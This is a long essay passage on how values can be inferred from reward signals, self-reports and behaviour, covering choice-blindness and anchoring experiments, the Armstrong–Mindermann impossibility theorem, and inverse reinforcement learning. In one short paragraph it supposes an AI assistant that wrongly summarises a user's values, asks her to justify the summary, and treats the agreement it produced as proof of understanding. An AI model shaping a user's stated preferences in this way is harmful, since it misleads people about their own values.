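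The third reason is that people may have several reward functions, or none. The brain seems to learn values through more than one system, and these systems may not use the same rewards. The experiments on salt-starved and thirsty rats give some support to this concern, since a change in bodily state altered one response at once and left the other unchanged. An AI that found two reward functions in Ines would need a way to choose between them.

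de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, answers the worry about brain stimulation by separating the reward signal from what the agent is trying to achieve. He compares the signal to light on the retina, which is evidence of how far away an object is but is not itself the distance. On his view, rewards are evidence of a quantity he calls basic value, and stimulating the brain produces misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. The target stays fixed while the agent's estimates of it change. But he accepts that learning will fail if the signals are systematically misleading, and gives the example of an agent whose real target is healthy eating and whose reward signal responds to sugar. Someone who had only the signal to go on would conclude that the agent's target was sugar.

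## People who defend choices they did not make

Someone who can't work out Ines's values from her reward signals could ask her. Steiner doubted that introspection is good at ranking possible worlds, but most of us assume we can at least say which of two things we have just chosen, and why. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden tested this assumption by secretly swapping people's choices. Most participants accepted at least one swap, and many explained why they preferred an option they had turned down a moment earlier.

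### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected. The experimenter then asked why they had chosen it.

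Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 went through 354 swaps between them and noticed 46, or 13 per cent, at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters described the trick and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the swapped photographs. Including these, the total was at most 26 per cent. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose than when they had two or five seconds. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. In an earlier version on a computer, people missed nearly two thirds of the swaps, even though an eye tracker showed that they looked at the faces both before and after choosing.

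When the experimenters described such an experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted the swap.

Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for swapped choices and for real ones. Some reasons fitted only the face in the participant's hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman cited the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photo. Other reasons fitted only the original choice. One participant praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling, so the participant had kept some trace of the first choice.

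### Swapped moral opinions

Few people care much about a choice between strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same thing with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Half rated abstract principles, and the other half rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as prostitution and sheltering illegal immigrants.

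Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the opposite statements underneath, next to the same ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor everyone's email now seemed to have agreed that they should be allowed to. The experimenter then asked the participant to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

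People corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, usually by saying that they must have misread something. But 69 per cent of people accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who saw only transcripts judged that 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

The more extreme a rating was, the more likely people were to catch its reversal, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no better at catching reversals than anyone else.

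Hall and colleagues hesitate to say that people who argue against an opinion a minute after giving it never really held it, because they would have to conclude that about half of Swedes have no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They could blame the questionnaire instead, but it was much like the surveys other psychologists rely on.

### How long the new opinion lasts

If people only went along with the experimenter to avoid a fuss, their opinions should soon return to what they were before. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. On a tablet, 140 participants marked their agreement with political proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which had been moved to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read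 these answers aloud, and the other half also gave reasons for them. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and again about a week later.

The participants accepted 52 per cent of the altered answers. When they accepted one, their next rating was on the opposite side from their original 73 per cent of the time, and a week later it was still on that side 41 per cent of the time. For unaltered answers, the figures were 11 and 12 per cent.

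This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people mostly accepted changes to opinions they were less sure of, and such opinions may drift anyway. A fairer comparison counts all the altered answers, including those that people corrected. Compared with unaltered answers, these moved about 13 points towards the false answer within minutes, but the shift had shrunk to about 5 points after a week. Among people who accepted a change, those who had given reasons for it moved about 10 points further at first than those who had only read it aloud. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

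Other follow-ups are less consistent. Strandberg and colleagues report that an experiment with faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* changed people's preferences at first but not a week later. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found no change in voting intentions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017), although earlier Swedish work had found one. Their participants were also less confident about swapped answers than about genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the swap.

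Psychologists have long suspected that choosing something makes people like it more, but this is hard to test. Suppose Ines carelessly gives two mugs the same rating, picks the blue one, and then rates it higher. She may have liked it better all along, and her choice only revealed that preference. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains how this can make preferences seem to change when they haven't. One solution is to have people choose blindly, so their choices can't depend on what they already like. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people rated faces they had picked blindly more highly than before, even after learning that the choice had been random.

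### Prices from a social security number

In the experiments with faces and opinions, participants received false information about themselves. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, changed people's valuations without giving them any such information. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Some of them would actually have to buy something, under rules that made it best to state their true maximum.

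The students with the highest digits offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. The last column of this table divides the average price for the keyboard by the average price for the trackball:

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Keyboard ÷ trackball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | 1.9 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | 2.3 |
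| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | 2.2 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | 1.6 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | 2.1 |

Every group valued a keyboard at roughly two trackballs, whatever the prices. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Like the monkeys with their juices, the students had a fairly stable exchange rate between similar goods, but they did not seem to have a settled price for either one.

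Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, and that their first decision sets a precedent. Suppose a student whose digits are 25 would pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine, and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If she happens to say yes to the average wine at $25, then to be consistent she must offer more than $25 for the rare one. An economist who saw only her later choices would find them orderly and might wrongly conclude that her values were fixed from the start.

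She might instead have taken the number as a hint about what the wine costs in shops. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which has no shop price. They played it to 132 people, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. On average, the first group later asked for 40 cents to hear more of it, and the second group asked for 60.

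Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, reports no significant effect on what people would pay for any of six products, and another team failed to reproduce the effect for unpleasant experiences. But Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), found clear effects on prices in their own experiments. After combining these with earlier studies, they conclude that the effect is real but varies in size, and found no sign that selective publication had produced it. The effect was stronger when the arbitrary numbers fell within the range people might plausibly pay, as the idea of an acceptable range would predict.

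### Interpreting oneself

One explanation is that people find out what they want by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. If Ines finds her gym shoes by the door and can't remember putting them there, she may conclude that she had meant to train. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people always learn their own attitudes this way, although they have evidence about themselves that others lack, such as their inner speech and feelings. If so, the participants with swapped photographs were interpreting themselves as usual. They had good evidence that they had chosen the face in the photograph they were holding, and they worked out why someone like them would have chosen it.

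The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and instead make up plausible ones. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present choice blindness as a way to continue that work. Reasons for real and swapped choices sound alike, which suggests to some that people invent both. Strandberg and colleagues cite Dennett for the possibility that all introspective reports are invented. But reports can sound alike and still have different origins, just as an honest witness and a well-rehearsed liar may give the same testimony.

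Even if all self-knowledge is interpretation, values could still exist in the brain. On Carruthers's view, Ines could have a definite desire in her brain and misinterpret it, as her flatmate might. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater, who has worked with the Lund group, takes the more radical view that the mind has no hidden store of preferences. He thinks people improvise what they want, using their memories of earlier choices as a guide. If he is right, neither a brain scan nor an honest interview could uncover a complete set of pre-existing values. The swapping experiments don't show whether Carruthers or Chater is right, because they test how people explain their choices, not what produced the choices.

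### Noticing without objecting

A less surprising explanation is that people forgot a choice they didn't much care about, or noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports experiments at the University of Tübingen that support the second possibility. In the main experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs on a screen and guessed which had scored higher in a competition. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer then showed them the photograph they hadn't chosen for five seconds before they explained their choice.

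Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later told them about the swaps and showed them a sheet of all the pairs, they correctly picked out 84 per cent of the swapped ones and rarely picked any that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised, had also widened during swaps they didn't mention. Ten people had never objected, yet they picked out nearly seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for them anyway.

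Swaps were easier to notice in this experiment than in the original, because there were more of them and people had more time to look at each picture before speaking. Participants also guessed other people's taste instead of stating their own. And a widened pupil doesn't prove that someone was aware of the swap. But given these results, we can't safely assume that people who don't mention a swap failed to notice it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable, so people stay silent partly because they trust the experimenter.

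Politeness explains the political experiments less well. Participants who noticed that the tablet showed the wrong answer could have pressed a button to correct it, and they would have had little reason to report a changed opinion a week later.

### What stays stable

Many values are too stable for people to be inventing them from nothing each time. Strandberg and colleagues cite a large study in which people's party allegiance stayed the same over almost four decades. In their own experiment, the ratings that the tablet did not alter hardly changed in a week. People were also better at correcting altered answers when their original answers had been both confident and extreme. Their average confidence was 70 out of 100 for the answers they corrected and 56 for those they did not.

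This is what we would expect if the experiments mostly affect weak preferences, but not all the evidence fits. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that making a choice more relevant to children and adolescents didn't change how often they missed a swap. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) conclude from three studies in *I once was blind* that the method can change religious beliefs and attitudes, which people often regard as central to who they are.

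Stable values are also consistent with the idea that people interpret themselves. A woman who has voted for one party for 40 years has strong evidence about which party she supports, so she would reach the same interpretation every time. She would also find it hard to believe a questionnaire result that put her on the other side. The student with the wine shows how remembered decisions can keep later ones consistent. So the evidence gives good reason to trust people's firm, long-held values, whether they find these by looking inward or by remembering how they have lived, but less reason to trust an exact answer to a question they have never considered.

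### Asking people what they value

An interviewer who wants to know what Ines values can ask the same question on different days and with the wording reversed, and make it clear that mistakes are normal and easy to correct. She should usually trust Ines's rankings of similar things more than any price Ines puts on them. Hall and colleagues also suggest finding out which changes to an option people care about enough to notice. If Ines's flatmate changed Ines's evening class from yoga to spinning and Ines didn't object, she may not have cared much which it was, whatever she had said. The Tübingen results are a reason for caution here too, since she might have kept quiet out of politeness.

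Companies that train AI systems often pay annotators to compare pairs of answers, and use their choices to teach the systems what people prefer. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, experimenters swapped four choices made by each of 50 annotators, and 39 of the annotators missed all four swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* argues that it makes no difference whether the annotators failed to notice, because an annotator who notices and says nothing leaves the same wrong label in the data. The result suggests that asking annotators to confirm and justify their choices would miss many errors. It doesn't show that existing data are wrong, because nobody normally swaps annotators' choices. The annotators were also judging unfamiliar text, on which few people have strong views, so we can infer little about their deeper values.

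Asking people about their values can also change their answers. Suppose an AI assistant interviews Ines, wrongly summarises her as caring more about her career than her friends, and asks her to explain why. If she accepts the summary and finds good reasons for it, she may sincerely agree with it a week later. The assistant could then take her agreement as proof that it had understood her.

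## Alice at poker: why behaviour leaves her values open

Watching what people do, instead of trusting what they say, can still fail to reveal their values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows this with a single hand of poker. Alice and Bob are playing Texas hold'em, in which each player makes the best hand from two private cards and five shared ones. Alice has two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Her three kings and two tens beat anything Bob could have except the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, giving up the hand, but she calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards.

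Perhaps she wants money and expects to win. There are 990 pairs of cards that Bob could be holding, and only one of them beats her. Or perhaps she loves Bob, wants to put him in a good mood by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand, the two desires rank the outcomes in exactly opposite ways:

| What Alice believes | If she wants money | If she wants Bob to win |
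|---|---|---|
| She has the better hand | Call | Fold |
| Bob has the better hand | Fold | Call |

Her call rules out two of the four combinations of belief and desire, but she could still have either desire. We could work out what she wants if we knew what she believed about Bob's cards, and vice versa. Davidson's interpreter had the same difficulty with beliefs and meanings. Asking Alice may not help, since people have good reasons to mislead others about both their poker tactics and love lives.

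### Dividing a person in two

To generalise the example, Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is the function that turns a reward function into a policy. It covers everything that comes between wanting and doing, including false beliefs, limited skill and biases. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy that the person actually follows, the pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person when

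p(R) = π.

In this argument, the observer already knows Alice's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and how the world responds to her actions. No real observer knows this much. The only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Suppose Alice always knows who has the better hand. She calls when she does and folds when Bob does. The obvious interpretation is that she wants money and chooses sensibly, but it is only one of several compatible pairs:

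| Planner | Better hand: call | Better hand: fold | Worse hand: call | Worse hand: fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, wants money | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reversed, wants to lose | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The *indifferent* planner calls with the better hand and folds with the worse, whatever its reward function, so it can be paired with a reward of zero for every action. The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever Alice does and 0 to anything else, so the planner calls in the first situation and folds in the second. The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward function is the negative of the greedy one, giving −1 to whatever Alice does and 0 to anything else, so this planner makes the same choices.

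These three "degenerate" pairs predict Alice perfectly, but none describes anything we would ordinarily call her values. The pair in the last row is more disturbing because it describes a recognisable desire: this Alice wants to lose to Bob but always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

When someone interferes with an agent, its behaviour can also be interpreted in more than one way. Armstrong imagines a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Perhaps it always wanted to press the first button and the switch overrides it, or it always wanted to press the second and the switch lets it do so. It may also want to press whichever button the switch selects. The same question applies to the monkeys whose choices changed under an electric current.

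### Any reward function will fit

For any reward function, some planner turns it into Alice's policy. The indifferent planner does this for all of them, because it ignores its input and always outputs her policy.

The toy case has four possible policies and, if rewards can only be 0 or 1, 16 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function. For each of the 16 reward functions, the same number of planners, 4<sup>15</sup> or about 1.07 billion, produce Alice's behaviour. So an observer who starts out treating every planner as equally likely learns nothing about Alice's reward function from watching her.

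Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison suits the model answer better than the brain-state answer. If Alice's wants are states of her brain, then what she wants is a fact about what is, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

How badly could an AI do if it tried to serve Alice without knowing her reward function? *Regret* measures this. It is the difference between the reward she could have had under the best policy and the reward she gets under the policy the AI follows:

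regret = V*(R) − V<sup>π</sup>(R).

Suppose the AI must turn left or right on Alice's behalf, and each turn has a reward between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, when the turn it takes is worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the AI always turns left, some reward function gives it this regret. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward in that case is 0, so its expected regret is 1. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that every policy has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function. They were studying an AI that sees a corrupted version of its reward, but the result also applies to an AI that knows nothing about the planner. One reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS 2018, a machine learning conference that published its reviews, saw little new in this part and thought the main contribution was the result about simplicity.

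### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists regularly face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but we can dismiss the angels as a needless complication. We might hope to dismiss the degenerate pairs in the same way.

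Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. The shortest program for any pair compatible with Alice also gives us her policy, because we can run the pair's planner on its reward function. A few more lines of code turn this policy into a degenerate pair. The indifferent pair needs a planner that always returns the policy and a reward that is always zero. The greedy pair needs a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the minimum complexity. If the shortest program were a million bits long and the extra code never took more than 300, every degenerate pair would need at most 1,000,300 bits.

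The reversed pair costs just as little. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

So if the sensible pair fits Alice, the pair with both parts reversed also fits, and its program needs only two extra minus signs.

Even a small difference in length can matter a great deal, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the minus signs took ten bits, the original pair would be about a thousand times as probable as its reverse. A NeurIPS reviewer raised a related worry about the submitted version, which set no upper limit on the length of the extra code. But the reversed pair could also be the shorter one. A programmer can write a planner that looks for the lowest number as easily as one that looks for the highest, so which pair is shorter may depend on the programming language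 rather than on Alice.

### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, and that any compatible pair is close in length to its reverse. Both proofs require a language in which the extra code is short. They conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the minimum, but describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative.

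One of these arguments is that a sensible pair has to contain a great deal of information about people's mistakes. In the experiment with social security numbers, a full account has to include how strongly the arbitrary digits affect prices for each person, and why the effect is greater for some goods than for others. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A particular sensible pair therefore reflects many judgements that Alice's policy doesn't settle. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their conduct, without success.

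These arguments make it likely that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture is that it is more complicated than the shortest program for Alice's behaviour, which is itself complicated. If people really do contain something like goals and a method of pursuing them, the shortest program might have to include both. The sensible pair could then be the shortest of all, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to be built from it. But many other ways of dividing Alice's policy will have about the same length, so it would be a coincidence if the sensible one were the shortest. The conjecture is plausible, but it has much weaker support than the two proofs.

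### Changing the measure of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, which is why their proofs cover only languages in which simple operations have short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But whoever designs a language to make the sensible pair short must already know which pair is sensible, so they have only hidden that assumption in the language.

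We could also count running time as well as length. The greedy pair looks wasteful by this measure, because its planner has to check every action against the policy. If Alice had ten actions to choose from, it would run the policy ten times to make one choice. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so that pair does as well as before. Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to speed up the greedy pair if the planner can read the code of its reward function. It can then find the policy in that code and follow it. In a note introducing Armstrong's online summary of the result, Rohin Shah says that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the ways machine learning researchers favour simple models, though he takes it to suggest that those would fail too.

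A commenter on the summary suggested that everyday examples could rule out the absurd pairs. That morning they had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. They thought this was enough to reject any reward function on which they had wanted to be stabbed, and that many such examples might leave few harmful reward functions. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but a huge number of others remain, and someone who adds enough examples to exclude them all has in effect written the right one by hand. The two never agreed on how many examples would be needed. But we observe only that the commenter made a sandwich, and we exclude a wish to be stabbed because we already assume that people who avoid stabbing themselves don't want to be stabbed.

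### The assumptions people share

In real life we could learn a lot about Alice by seeing how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does after glimpsing his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that this would normally reveal whether she was after money or love. But he says this works only because we interpret her behaviour in the narrow ways people interpret each other. In theory, Alice could love Bob and still act in every situation exactly like someone who wanted money. She would fold after seeing that he had the tens, and tell her friends she was there for the winnings. We don't consider this possibility because nobody we know is like that.

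Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and we cannot get them from observation alone. Lewis's Principle of Charity is one, since an interpreter who follows it expects Karl to want what he ought to want. Dennett's rule of first attributing desires for survival, comfort and food is another.

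Most of us can tell when someone is angry, and nearly everyone thinks that being drunk makes people less rational. We agree on such judgements even though, by the theorem, behaviour fits every reward function equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. This explains the agreement well, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true, because two people with the same prejudice will also tend to agree about a stranger.

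Armstrong calls the problem of learning people's values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers can find out which assumptions people already use and build those into the AI, without having to work out the right ones from first principles. He also thinks these assumptions partly define what human values are. On this view, Alice's values aren't simply there in the world to be discovered, though we can find out what people would take them to be.

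A critic replied that the AI would then have to infer people's assumptions, which is no easier than inferring their preferences. The critic also rejected any AI that would treat someone as having certain values just because other people, who might be misinformed or confused, currently think so. Armstrong agreed that inferring assumptions was no easier, but thought that both could be done. Besides behaviour, his plan relies on evidence about how people represent situations in their heads.

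Dennett can accept most of this, because he already allowed that two interpretations of a person may be equally good. But his usual test is how well an interpretation predicts, and every compatible pair predicts Alice perfectly. His other test, that a real pattern allows a shorter description, may not favour the sensible pair either. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes his approach from Dennett's by its purpose. Dennett interprets people to predict them, while Armstrong wants to find out what they prefer so that an AI can satisfy it. Using the angel theory to predict an eclipse would do us no harm, but an AI that used the reversed pair would help Alice lose her money, even though it could predict her play perfectly.

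### Rewards of nearly rational people

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the theorem by assuming a planner, such as one that always chooses the best action or a Boltzmann-rational one that chooses better actions more often. Even then, behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward function. Doubling every reward, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the best choices unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because the person still ranks everything the same way. Other ambiguities are more serious, but observers may be able to resolve them by watching the person in many environments. That can't resolve the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because an unknown planner could produce the observed behaviour in every environment.

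*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out how much remains unknown when the planner is known and the environment is fixed. The agent chooses by a noisy rule like Boltzmann rationality and takes future rewards into account, with a reward one step ahead counting for β times as much as one now. We can then give every state s a number Φ(s) and change the reward function to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

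where s′ is the next state. The agent will behave exactly as before. For example, let β be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at Ines's gym and 0 everywhere else:

| Reward for Ines | Riding to the gym | Working out, then going home | Turning straight back home |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second function | −9 | 11 | 10 |

Riding to the gym and working out is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on the first function and −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9 on the second. Riding there and turning back is worth 0 on both, and so is staying at home. However long we watched her, we couldn't tell whether she hates the ride and loves being at the gym, or doesn't mind the ride and mildly enjoys the workout. An assistant that adopted the second function might work hard to spare her a ride that didn't bother her.

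Economists have the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the computer scientists' methods with those economists use to infer preferences from a series of choices. Researchers in both fields assume that people maximise some reward, and both find that several reward functions can explain the same choices. The methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. It is safe to assume that drivers choose fairly well, because few people want to take a slow and dangerous road. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that AI systems trained on human judgements can behave usefully even though those judgements only partly determine the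 reward.

Assuming noisy rationality is riskier when people make the same mistake repeatedly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models of human choice are wrong in most applications. Some recent work therefore assumes less about the planner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with several people who all choose imperfectly. For each person, the researchers set a limit in advance on how far that person's behaviour could fall short of the best. They then keep only the reward functions that fit all of these limits. Under some conditions, the resulting set is close to the set that would fit a perfect chooser, even if nobody in the data is nearly perfect. But the limits have to come from outside the data, and one that is too strict can exclude the true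 reward function. The method also keeps some useless reward functions, such as one that gives the same reward to everything, unless the researchers add further rules.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents who are still learning how to get what they want, and whose average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. From their behaviour, an observer can in general infer only which action they like best in each situation. If Ines eventually settles on the gym, we may learn that she prefers it to the pool and the sofa, but not which of those two she prefers. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can learn more, because a Boltzmann-rational Ines would choose her second favourite more often than her third. But to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational, she would have to know exactly how good each option was, which real people don't know.

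Alice's beliefs are as hard to infer from her behaviour as her desires are. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) suppose that an observer knows an AI's goal, and that the AI always does what it believes is best. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of each for ordinary patients. The observer must predict what it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. One model of the AI's beliefs gives the first treatment a 20 per cent chance of success in these patients and the second 80 per cent. Another gives the first 80 per cent and the second 40. Both models fit everything the AI has done so far, so nobody can tell from its record which treatment it will choose. In other cases, Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can rule out some choices without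 knowing which model is right.

### Behaviour without the brain

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the observer knows everything Alice would do, but not how her brain produces that behaviour. In his online summary, Armstrong also lets the observer study her brain's wiring, but he uses the wiring only to work out her policy. The theorem therefore shows that we can't derive her values from behaviour alone, unless we follow Samuelson and define her preferences as whatever she chooses, in which case she can never choose by mistake. It doesn't rule out deriving her values from her brain. Two Alices could act alike in every possible situation and still differ in what goes on inside them. One might call because she has calculated the odds from her cards, and the other because she has watched Bob's face and hopes to lose.

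## Looking for preferences inside Alice's algorithm

Armstrong tries to get past the theorem by looking for the difference between those two Alices. Inspecting the steps by which each Alice makes decisions provides evidence that watching her behavior never could. The person inspecting them may still have to judge which steps count as wanting.

### Two programs that both call

In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong writes Alice's poker play as a short program. It has two ways of judging her chances. One, h₁, looks at her cards and the shared cards and assumes that Bob's hand is random. The other, h₂, looks only at how Bob behaves. The program combines them as

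P = a h₁ + (1 − a) h₂,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each one counts. Alice calls if P is greater than 0.5 and folds otherwise. In a second version of the program, she calls if P is less than 0.5.

In this hand h₁ is about 0.999, because only one of Bob's 990 possible hands beats hers. Suppose that h₂ is 0.1, because Bob has been so confident:

| Alice calls if P is | a | P | What she does | Natural interpretation |
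|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Calls | Wants to win and expects to |
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | Calls | Wants to lose and expects to |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | Folds | Wants to win but expects to lose |
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Folds | Wants to lose but expects to win |

An observer who sees Alice call can't tell the first row from the second, but a programmer who reads the code can.

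These programs behave the same only in some hands. If Bob looked worried, the Alice in the first row would still call and the Alice in the second would fold. The theorem is about people who behave the same in every situation, but it is easy to write a program that does this and raises the same difficulty. Suppose Alice computes Q = 1 − P and calls if Q is less than 0.5. She now behaves like the original Alice in every hand, although the sign in her program has changed. She wants to win if Q is her estimate of the chance of losing, but she wants to lose if Q is a hopelessly bad estimate of the chance of winning. We therefore have to interpret Q before we can infer what she wants from the sign.

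Armstrong has the same worry about h₂. He thinks h₁ clearly measures the quality of Alice's hand, because it rises whenever her hand improves. But h₂ depends only on how confident Bob seems. If Alice thinks he is a good bluffer, she may take his confidence as a sign of poor cards, and a low h₂ would mean she expects to win. The program in the third row would still fold, but in order to lose.

It would be more reasonable to call h₂ an estimate of Alice's chances if it had more structure. For example, h₂ might learn, moving in the right direction each time Bob shows his cards, or it might also take account of Alice's cards and rise when they are better. Armstrong believes that when a system is complicated enough inside and copes well with the world, only a few interpretations of its parts make sense.

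His other example is the party game Codenames, in which Bob gives a one-word clue and Alice has to find the card he means. The cards left are "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice", and Bob says "Aquatic". Alice's program contains a map of how closely Bob associates words, and it picks the card closest to the clue. The map is wrong, so she picks "New York" instead of "Dolphin". Each time she learns from a mistake, the map becomes less accurate. She could be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or losing on purpose with a map of what he doesn't mean.

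Armstrong would say Alice was trying to win if the map belonged to a larger model of Bob that became active whenever she saw or thought about him, and if it worked as a map of words in other contexts. This is a sensible but charitable reading. The map itself doesn't track anything in Bob's head, and we count it as a mistaken belief because of the larger model it belongs to and how it works in other contexts.

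### Models with labels

People don't contain a single number to compare with 0.5. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong looks instead for fragments of models, such as the passing thoughts "I want chocolate now" and "I'm irrational around them". In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he says that people often model a real or imagined situation and label some of the actions or outcomes in it as better or worse than others. He defines a *proto-preference* as such a model together with its label.

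In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gave the example of someone going to the cinema who would prefer to take a friend. Her model contains the film, herself and the friend's presence or absence, and almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting it. For the same reason, no one can work out from it what she would want in other circumstances.

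Investigators could look for the models directly, infer them from regret and surprise, or trust what people say when they have no reason to lie. Only the direct method can distinguish two people who behave identically, because the others rely on behaviour and a judgement about which behaviour to trust. For example, Armstrong expects more honesty from a relaxed person confiding in a computer than from a worker with an insecure job speaking on stage in front of the whole office.

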